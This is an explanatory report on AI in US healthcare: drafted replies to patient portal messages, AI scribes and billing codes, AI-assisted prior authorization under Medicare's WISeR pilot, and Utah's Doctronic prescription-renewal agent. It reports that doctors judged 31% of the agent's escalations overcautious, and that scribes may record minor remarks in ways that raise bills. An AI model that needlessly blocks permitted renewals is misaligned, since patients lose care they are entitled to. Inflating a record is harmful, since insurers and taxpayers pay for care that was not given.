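The software also drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports the researchers' estimate that reading a message and its draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. If a message takes 20 seconds to read, the draft adds another 27 seconds, so reading one unwanted draft would cancel the time saved by using another. The researchers can't tell for certain from the logs whether staff read the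 drafts they didn't use.

A larger study at Columbia University's medical center found a similar conflict between the results for replies that used drafts and the results for the whole inbox. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study's data on 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025. Patients got an answer 29.5% sooner when the clinician used a draft, but the overall time to a reply rose by 8.6% after the hospital introduced the tool in December 2024. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* attributes part of the rise to the work of reviewing drafts. Other changes at the hospital could also have contributed, and clinicians may again have used the drafts for messages they would have answered quickly anyway.

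Overall, the Columbia clinicians did not work less after hours. Using a draft made them less likely to reply after hours to test-result questions that arrived during the day, but more likely to reply after hours to messages that arrived in the evening or at weekends. Doctors may be more tempted to answer from home when a draft is ready. These results changed with the definition of working hours, so they are less certain than the results for reply times.

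*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a smaller study of 122 physicians in San Diego, also found no time saved. The physicians spent longer reading messages and no less time replying, and their replies grew longer.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes a live pilot in which clinicians used 17.5% of drafts and sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. That 2.6% is far below the share of faulty drafts that physicians sent unedited in the simulation. It is reassuring that clinicians in the pilot rarely copied drafts wholesale, but this doesn't show how many errors survived in the drafts they edited. Most of the live pilots used GPT-4, a model from 2023, so their results may understate the quality of today's drafts.

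### The Dartmouth study

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much of a draft a clinician would have to change. They extracted 146,000 conversations, each a patient's message and a clinician's reply, from 610,000 messages from a rural American health system. They used nearly all of these conversations for training. They tested on only 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic, and no clinician used the drafts to answer a patient.

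To score a draft, a language model checks whether each sentence of the clinician's own reply has a passage in the draft that means the same thing. The clinician would have to add any sentence that has no match, and delete any text left over in the draft. Suppose she wrote five sentences, and a ten-sentence draft matches two of them. The draft covers 40% of her reply, and she would keep 20% of the draft. The score is the harmonic mean of the two figures, 2 × 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2), or about 0.27. The researchers interpret this as a 27% reduction in editing.

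The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, scored 0.26 on the partly synthetic messages. On real replies from clinicians, the researchers tested only small models that could run on the hospital's own server, and the best training method averaged 0.15.

Even a good draft can score badly, because clinicians differ so much in what they would write. One clinician's reply scored only 0.24 when used as the draft for another clinician. The score also leaves out the time spent reading the draft and counts deleting a sentence the same as writing one.

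Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* warns that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. That is plausible, but the researchers have not measured editing time yet. Burdick, who co-wrote the study, guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content.

The content of the drafts is more informative than the overall score. The table compares clinicians' replies with the small models' drafts, averaged over the three sets of test messages.

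| Content | Clinicians' replies | Drafts without adaptation | Drafts after training on past replies | Drafts after further training on what a good reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 85% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 26% | 31% |

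Without adaptation, the models gave answers when a clinician would have asked a question first. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft reply discussed the medication and her diet, but a physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest that general models do this because developers train them to be helpful, which encourages them to offer an explanation and a treatment straight away. In medicine this can lead to overdiagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

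Training on 144,000 real conversations did not teach the models to ask about symptoms, probably because busy clinicians rarely ask either. Only 5% of the 300 test replies that clinicians had sent in the course of their work contained such a question. The average of 36% is higher because the other two test sets used replies by clinicians paid to write them, who worked from a form with a separate box for each kind of content. The nurses who wrote one of those sets also answered as if they had unlimited time. The drafts therefore fell well short of an ideal reply but were much closer to ordinary practice.

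### The case for drafts

Clinicians often feel better with the drafts even when the drafts save no time. In a five-week pilot at Stanford, 162 clinicians used about 20% of the drafts, and their reading and writing times did not change. But HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* reports that their average task burden score fell from 61.31 to 47.26, and that work exhaustion also fell. The pilot had no comparison group, and enthusiasts may have influenced the result, since Hu and colleagues put the number surveyed at 73. Still, starting from a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch. In another pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, 72% of the clinicians surveyed thought the tool could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought it could reduce their time in the inbox.

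The drafts also tend to have a kinder tone. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024), 16 primary care physicians rated replies and preferred the AI drafts to clinicians' replies for tone and empathy. The AI drafts were also longer and harder to read, which could be a problem for some patients.

Extra content in a draft can help patients, but clinicians may keep more of it than they should. In an experiment at Mass General Brigham, GPT-4 answered 100 invented questions from cancer patients. Its replies explained more than the oncologists' own but gave less direct instructions. The oncologists considered 58.3% of them fit to send unedited, but thought that 7.1% could put the patient at risk, usually because they didn't urge immediate medical care. The drafts the oncologists edited were still more like GPT-4's originals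 than like the replies the oncologists had written unaided. The oncologists may have kept GPT-4's additions because the additions were useful. But if a draft also influences what a physician thinks to include, she is less likely to notice when it omits a necessary instruction to go to hospital.

The case for drafts is therefore stronger for routine requests than for symptoms, and patients seem to make a similar distinction. In a survey of 1,185 patients described in TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?*, 57.4% preferred a faster AI reply about logistics such as appointments and refills, but 63.1% would wait for a professional to answer a medical question. In the 40 interviews covered by TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*, nearly everyone wanted a clinician to review the drafts, and most wanted to be told about the AI,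 which disclosure laws also address.

Drafts of routine messages may also save more time than drafts of clinical ones. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which physicians spent the most time per message on those interpreting clinical information, but the most time in total on scheduling edits, which were frequent. A wrong appointment time is also easier to catch than a missing warning about a blood clot.

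## Billing codes and insurance approvals

In the United States, a signed visit note is also the basis of a bill. Software now helps clinics turn notes into billing codes and helps insurers decide which treatments to pay for. People still check much of this work, but often for an employer that earns more if they accept the software's output.

### From note to claim

A clinic sends the insurer a claim, which lists codes for the patient's diagnoses and for what the clinician did. Office visit codes for a patient the practice already knows run from 99211 (level 1) to 99215 (level 5), and insurers pay more for each higher level. The level depends on how difficult the clinician's decisions were or how much time she spent on the patient that day, and the note has to support the level billed. The insurer pays the claim, reduces it or rejects it, usually without reading the note.

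A scribe may suggest codes with its draft note, and the clinician accepts or changes them when signing it. Other programs read signed notes and propose codes to a professional coder, who checks them before the claim goes out. Some hospitals also let software code simple work, such as routine X-rays, on its own. Coders then see only the cases the software escalates and perhaps a sample of the rest.

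Vendors market scribes partly as a way to increase income. *Policy brief*, an article on scribes and coding, cites a July 2025 announcement in which the scribe maker Ambience Healthcare advertised that its product improves "revenue-cycle performance", meaning coding, billing and collecting payment. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analysed online comments in which several clinicians doubted that a scribe let them see more patients, but others valued it for capturing the wording that insurers require.

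### Fuller records or inflated bills

AI scribes seem to raise billing, though the best measurements show only small increases. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not, across 1.2 million visits. Per visit, adoption was associated with 0.04 more relative value units (RVUs), the points Medicare uses to price each service. A level 4 visit with an established patient is worth 0.62 more physician-work RVUs than a level 3 visit, so if the study counted only those RVUs, moving about one visit in fifteen from level 3 to level 4 would explain the whole increase.

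Adopters also generated 1.81 more RVUs a week, probably in large part because they saw 0.8 more patients. According to the consultancy Advisory Board (2026), the gain was worth roughly $3,000 per physician a year. HIT Consultant reports that the extra visits in Rotenstein and colleagues' study of five health systems brought in just $167 per clinician a month.

A broader analysis found a clearer trend but is weaker evidence about its cause. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found that, at six large health systems that had adopted scribes, visits shifted toward levels 4 and 5 between 2018 and 2024. Ambient scribes only became common near the end of that period, and the American rules for choosing a visit's level changed in 2021, so scribes can't explain the whole shift. People in the industry sound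 more certain about the cause. Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all agreed in private that scribes were raising coding intensity.

The benign explanation for the higher billing codes is that doctors used to bill for less work than they did. Suppose a patient comes in with knee pain, and the doctor also adjusts his diabetes and blood pressure drugs but has time to write up only the knee. An ambient scribe records all three problems, and the higher code matches the work. Trilliant considers fuller documentation the likely explanation. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, Trilliant's chief research officer, Allison Oakes, still calls for AI-assisted billing that auditors can inspect.

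The less benign explanation is that the software records a passing remark about blood pressure as a problem the doctor managed, so the visit gets a higher billing code although the patient got no extra care. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* describes an analysis of maternity care which found that many patients with a particular diagnosis in their records never received a transfusion or other appropriate treatment. The mismatch contributed to about $22 million in extra spending in 2023 and 2024. Some of those patients may have had the condition in a form too mild to treat, in which case the insurer paid more for an accurate code that made no difference to the patient.

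Claims data cannot separate the two explanations, because both produce the same claim. Insurers rejected adopters' claims no more often than other physicians' claims, but this is weak evidence for the benign explanation because insurers seldom read the notes. An auditor would need to compare the code with a recording of the visit. In an interview with NIHCM, a healthcare research foundation, the health economist Hannah Neprash calls for evidence on whether any extra spending buys better care. She says insurers have ways to fight inflated coding but may instead pass the cost on to consumers and taxpayers. Cigna, a large American insurer, announced in 2025 that it would pay for some high-level visits at one level lower when the codes on the claim did not seem to justify the price. A physician's software may therefore raise a code and an insurer's software may lower it without anyone reading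 the note.

### A request for approval, step by step

Prior authorization moves the dispute to before the treatment. A request for a steroid injection into the spine, a common treatment for back pain, might go like this:

1. The doctor orders the injection, and the clinic's software checks whether the insurer requires approval.
2. The software, or a member of staff, collects the evidence from the EHR. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the guide to a Medicare pilot, asks for diagnosis and procedure codes, recent visit notes, scans, earlier treatments and the reasons why the patient needs this one. A language model may draft the justification.
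3. The insurer's software checks the formalities and then the medical evidence. In Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, a company that reviews requests for Medicare describes checking the patient's enrolment, the doctor's credentials and the procedure's eligibility before comparing the clinical documents with the coverage criteria.
4. If the request meets every criterion, the software can approve it immediately.
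5. If not, a clinician working for the insurer or its contractor reviews the file and either approves the request or signs a refusal.
6. After a refusal, the clinic can send more evidence and ask for a "peer-to-peer" call, in which the treating doctor argues the case with a doctor on the insurer's side. It can also treat the patient anyway and appeal if the insurer rejects the claim.

An error in the visit note can cause a refusal several steps later. If the scribe left out that the patient had already tried six weeks of physiotherapy, the clinic's software may report no earlier treatment, and the insurer's software may correctly mark the request as not meeting the insurer's criteria.

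A clinician checks an insurer's refusals but not necessarily its approvals. This protects patients from unreviewed denials, which some state laws also require, and the insurer bears the cost of a wrong approval. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* reports that 84% of commercial insurers in a survey released in 2025 used AI tools, though insurers have consistently said that they do not use AI to deny prior authorization requests. Some companies are exploring how to automate the whole exchange. *New Report*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, cites patent filings in which UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe software that could write a request, decide it, appeal a denial and review the appeal. The filings do not show that anyone uses such a system.

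### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and people with disabilities. Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorization. In 2023, less than 1% of its spending on outpatient items and services needed it, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

That changed in January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031 and covers 13 services, including spinal steroid injections, implanted nerve stimulators, kyphoplasty (a repair for fractured vertebrae) and skin substitutes for wounds. Financial Express lists the six states and the company reviewing requests in each: Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon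 in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona.

A doctor can skip the request for prior approval, but the company will then review the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and CMS allows unlimited resubmissions. CMS also plans to exempt doctors whose requests consistently meet the criteria.

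The companies earn money only from refusals. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for a refused request by taking the average regional spending on the treatment and applying a discount, the company's percentage share and an adjustment for the quality of the company's decisions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, puts the share at up to 20%, while HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at up to 25%.

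Suppose the average spending is $1,000 and the company's share is 20%. Leaving aside the discount, the company earns $200 from a refusal that stands and nothing from an approval. According to EFF, a CMS guide limits the reduction for low quality scores to between 5% and 10%, so even a company with poor scores would receive at least $180 for that refusal.

CMS argues that the payment rules discourage wrong refusals. The company receives nothing if a resubmission or appeal overturns its decision, and it pays for processing every resubmission. It can earn only one payment per patient for each service. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

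These rules work best when someone contests the refusal. If the patient gives up, the company can earn as much from a wrong refusal as from a right one unless an audit finds the error. Fu reports in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, offered to pay for his own injection after repeated denials. CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

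### Delays and refusals

CMS promised decisions within 72 hours through the companies' online portals. In April, Senator Cantwell's office reported that doctors in the University of Washington's medical system were waiting 15 to 20 days on average, compared with one to three days before the pilot. Almost 100 of their patients were waiting for spinal injections. Fu describes Richard Badalamente, 88, whose doctor requested an injection in early February. Virtix refused it at first but later approved it, and he received it in late April. By then he had gone from one cane to two and then to a walker. Virtix told Fu that it decides within a few days and that doctors may cause delays by sending incomplete documents or appealing late.

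In March, the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) for records of Medicare's AI prior authorization pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presents about 1,000 pages from the pilot's first months. One prior authorization request had gone unanswered for 83 days, and doctors in Ohio wrote of patients crying in pain while waiting for approval. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer had warned CMS that its software was unfinished and not fully tested. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

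EFF published more than 800 further pages of records in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*). Within three months of the launch, CMS had sent at least four of the six companies requests for information or for plans to correct their performance, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. CMS took formal corrective action against Virtix, but the law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that the agency's findings concerned missed deadlines, not the AI's accuracy.

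The delays alone are therefore poor evidence that the software makes bad decisions. A faulty program could refuse a request in seconds, while waits of several weeks suggest broken portals and too few staff. The denials raise more doubt about accuracy. In a KFF Health News report carried by CBS News, James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, said he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, yet the refusal cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect AI hallucinations, though a hurried person could make the same mistakes. If the companies followed CMS's rule, a clinician reviewed both refusals before they went out. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said he had not heard of any hallucinations.

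The approval rates are also difficult to interpret. Friese said Humata's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval, but that figure excludes cases in which the system classifies the data as inadequate. In Washington, one contractor had approved 47% of the requests it had decided by the end of March, according to *New Report*. EFF counted over 20,000 refusals by two companies in the first three months, but Financial Express quotes EFF's figure as 5,944.

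Lawyers and critics interpret the 62% approval figure for Texas differently. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes it as the share of requests approved on the doctor's first try. *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of EFF's complaint, contrasts it with 84% after human review. If 62% is the share the software approved before a clinician looked, reviewers approved more than half of the remaining requests (22 of every 38), so they were not simply signing refusals. If it is the share approved in the first decision that doctors received, more than half of the refusals were later reversed, which would mean that review had let many weak refusals through.

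### Fewer procedures

In October, Neprash and Michael Barnett of Brown University published a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* with the first estimate of the pilot's effect on care. HealthDay (2026) reports that they compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered services by 19.5%. Services that did not need approval showed no significant change, TechTarget reports, so a general fall in treatment is unlikely to explain these drops.

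Records of procedures do not show whether the patients needed the care they did not get, which Neprash calls the key question, because they do not show whether a patient's pain went away without it. Some patients may also have been treated later or elsewhere. Some requests waited for weeks, so part of the fall may be treatment that took place after June. Bill Curry, a cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he might travel to Kansas for his injections, and a New Jersey doctor said that one of her patients had gone to hospital for more expensive care before the approval came.

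CMS has good reasons to look for waste. KFF's *Medicare Program Integrity* puts improper payments in traditional Medicare at $34.0 billion in 2026, though this figure includes payments with missing paperwork and is not an estimate of fraud. CMS says that unnecessary procedures can cause pain, bleeding and infection. It says that WISeR applies existing coverage rules and excludes emergencies, inpatient-only services and treatments where delay would put patients at substantial risk.

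CMS's case for the WISeR pilot is strongest for skin substitutes. According to KFF figures quoted by Financial Express, average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024. Yet most of the reported harm concerns back pain patients, whose treatments are part of the remaining $2 billion. The pilot includes skin substitutes only in states where a local Medicare coverage policy already applies to them.

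The pilot has so far survived opposition in Congress. In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CMS should have submitted the programme to lawmakers before starting it. In July, the Senate rejected the Democrats' attempt to end the pilot in a party-line vote, according to Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. CMS still plans to add services. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions, and a delay of several weeks could do much more damage for these services.

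### Reviewers who work for the payer

Unlike a doctor who signs a scribe's note, an insurer's reviewer has not met the patient and has only the file, which the software has already compared with the criteria. A peer-to-peer call may be her only contact with anyone who has examined the patient. Because the software approves the straightforward requests, she may come to expect that the cases reaching her should be refused. Agreeing with the software is also quick, and a refusal can save or earn her employer money.

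The treating doctor's practice earns money from the injection, so it is reasonable for a reviewer who doesn't treat the patient and has no such interest to check whether the patient needs it. This argument is weaker if the reviewer's employer profits from denying the request.

EFF argues that human review protects patients only if the reviewer has enough time to evaluate the request and the authority to overrule the AI. Of two older disputes with private insurers, the first is mainly about time and the second mainly about authority.

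Cigna's PxDx system compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis and flags combinations that the insurer does not cover. In 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a patient's file. Patients sued Cigna in 2023, alleging that its doctors signed denials in bulk without the individual review that the patients' plans promised.

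Cigna responds that PxDx is a simple tool for matching codes, does not use AI, and speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests. The review happens after treatment, so Cigna says it does not deny anyone care, but the patient may still receive the bill. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the lawsuit to go ahead.

UnitedHealth's nH Predict software estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital, based on the records of earlier patients. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued, alleging that UnitedHealth used the estimates to end payment early, against the advice of the patients' doctors. STAT, a health news site, reported that managers had told staff to keep stays within 1% of the software's prediction. If so, the staff had little authority to disagree. UnitedHealth says that nH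 Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need and does not make coverage decisions. The company says it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The lawsuit also alleges that patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. A success rate that high suggests that UnitedHealth's reviewers let some bad denials through, but it does not establish the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, and they may have unusually strong cases, so their results show little about the denials that nobody challenged.

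In October 2024, a US Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS disproportionately refused requests to cover care after a hospital stay. According to CEPR, a policy research group, the report also described how CVS began using an AI programme in 2021 to cover less of this care.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed. UnitedHealth had told patients in its plan documents that doctors and clinical staff would make coverage decisions, and the surviving claims depend on whether they did.

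## Prescription renewals, phone calls and scheduling done by AI agents

In Utah, an AI agent judges whether patients can keep taking drugs that a doctor once prescribed. Doctors began by checking every renewal, but under the state's plan they will eventually check only a small share. Agents that answer phones and move appointments have caused less controversy, although one now filters the calls that reach nurses at a cancer centre.

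### How Utah's agent handles a request

American law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Under an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the regulator concerned can agree not to enforce such a rule against one company for a limited time. The telehealth company Doctronic got the first such agreement for prescriptions, and its pilot became public in January 2026. The Utah office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in the title.

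Suppose a woman has no refills left on lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. She opens a free account on Doctronic's website and proves her identity through an outside service. She photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches hers. If it can't, she gets an email address for technical support and the process ends. Otherwise the software queries Surescripts, a national database of patients' prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it sends the case to a doctor.

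Next, a chatbot asks her which drug she takes and how, what it is for, whether it works, and whether she has noticed side effects or other symptoms. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses, laboratory tests, and any other drugs or supplements that might interact with this one. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines. If the renewal fits the guidelines, the software sends her pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, labeled as the work of an AI system. If the case is complicated, the information conflicts or the drug may be harming her, it refers her to a doctor licensed in Utah. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist can also refer the renewal to one. The fee at launch was $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

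Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their primary care provider about a renewal, so the provider may not find out. The company does send the data to Surescripts, so a provider whose EHR is connected can see the renewal by checking the patient's medication history.

### Permitted drugs and missing information

The agreement lists 192 drugs for common conditions, including statins, antidepressants, inhalers, contraceptives and diabetes tablets. The agent cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and the list leaves out injectables. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache remedy containing the sedative butalbital from the list.

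Some of the remaining drugs carry serious risks. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) described the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it also proposed that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel have current laboratory results on file. Under the proposal, the software would ask these patients about bleeding before each refill, their first supply would last only 30 days, and they would see a doctor after about 90 days. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug that can disturb the body's salts, the memo proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these drugs.

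The memo mainly concerns information the agent lacks. A Surescripts record shows which drugs a patient has received, but an EHR may also show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data. The patient may not think to mention any of these. The agent also cannot take measurements. A comment in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can check a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril.

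The office replied that doctors and pharmacists often renew prescriptions with no more information than this. Doctors covering for colleagues approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states, including Utah, can supply an emergency refill using only the dispensing record. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so requiring an electronic health record could exclude many of the patients the pilot is meant to help. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and record the reason when they decline.

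This is a fair argument against holding software to a standard that doctors don't meet, but it is weaker as evidence of safety, which the office admitted. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her, whereas past results matter most in long-term treatment.

### Three phases of supervision

Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. In the third phase, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The software can escalate cases in all three phases.

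Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the later phases differently from the signed agreement, with a 10% sample in phase two and random sampling in phase three. Supervision would then be much lighter for the first renewals that no doctor has approved in advance. The signed agreement is the better source, and the state's list of contract changes does not include a smaller sample for phase two.

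Accounts also differ on whether the threshold of 250 refers to patients or prescriptions. The agreement sets it at 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. Each group of medications now advances separately, once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions within that group and the state has approved the move. In January, Becker's had already reported a separate threshold for each class.

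These rules could require very different amounts of checking. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions may come from far fewer than 250 patients. With a single total, the software could start renewing blood thinners without prior approval after doctors had checked 250 renewals of only statins and blood pressure tablets. If the new groups match the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will have checked at least 2,250 renewals before the last group advances. Groups with few requests could stay in phase one for the whole pilot.

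### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months, all from phase one. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9%. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with the agent in 97% of all recommended renewals.

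The results are easier to picture for 1,000 requests:

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, but the second agreed with the agent | 43 |
| Neither doctor agreed that the information was sufficient | 22 |
| Agent escalated and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| Agent escalated and the doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

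The 97% figure favors the software because, as Fierce Healthcare describes the process, the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had objected. The second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Doctors often disagree with each other, so a second opinion is a reasonable way to check whether an objection was unusual, but a second doctor might also have objected to some of the 655 renewals that the first approved.

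In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. That suggests the agent's judgement is within the normal range for doctors. It doesn't show that the agent collected the right information, because the doctors were asked whether a renewal was appropriate given what the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the agent and both doctors could all agree on a bad renewal.

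The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. They also judged cases that the software had already assessed, which may have encouraged automation bias. The state has since begun an independent review.

Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), which quotes the state's data sheet, notes that these patients were offered a video or phone appointment with a human clinician. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save patients time by reducing needless escalations, but it could also let through some cases that a doctor should see.

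According to the state's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with doctors as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. There was no robust evidence of benefit yet.

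Pavelle cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their drugs as prescribed, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. Faster renewals could prevent some of these deaths, but the pilot hasn't shown that they do. The early data also don't support Oskowitz's claim, quoted by Becker's, that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", because they include no comparison with renewals that doctors handled in the usual way.

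### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In a letter of 20 April, 11 of its 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that each refill requires a new judgement about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgement, a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

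The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that doctors were still approving every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the board but was speaking for himself, summed up the state's message in the earlier exchanges as "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it" in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

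The state's answer was good for phase one but weaker for phase three, when no doctor will see most renewals. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, likewise criticized human review that becomes "episodic rather than continuous". If the first results held, about 22 of every 1,000 requests would go to the pharmacy even though two doctors would have wanted more information. A monthly sample of 5% to 10% would include only one or two of those 22. Some of the 22 renewals would be harmless, since a doctor who wants another test may still renew the drug once the result arrives.

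The American College of Physicians (2026) also wrote to the board in June, urging it to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards but found little evidence of how the system performed before launch. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study of 500 urgent care visits in which its system's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time, but treating a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for years. Mello also worried that doctors would lose a useful prompt for care, because they use expiring prescriptions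 to bring patients in and check on other problems.

Mello's criticism in March that nobody planned an independent evaluation is weaker now that the state has started one and lists her among its advisers. The state had already promised to publish findings when it announced the program in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). It has also asked Doctronic to revise terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice.

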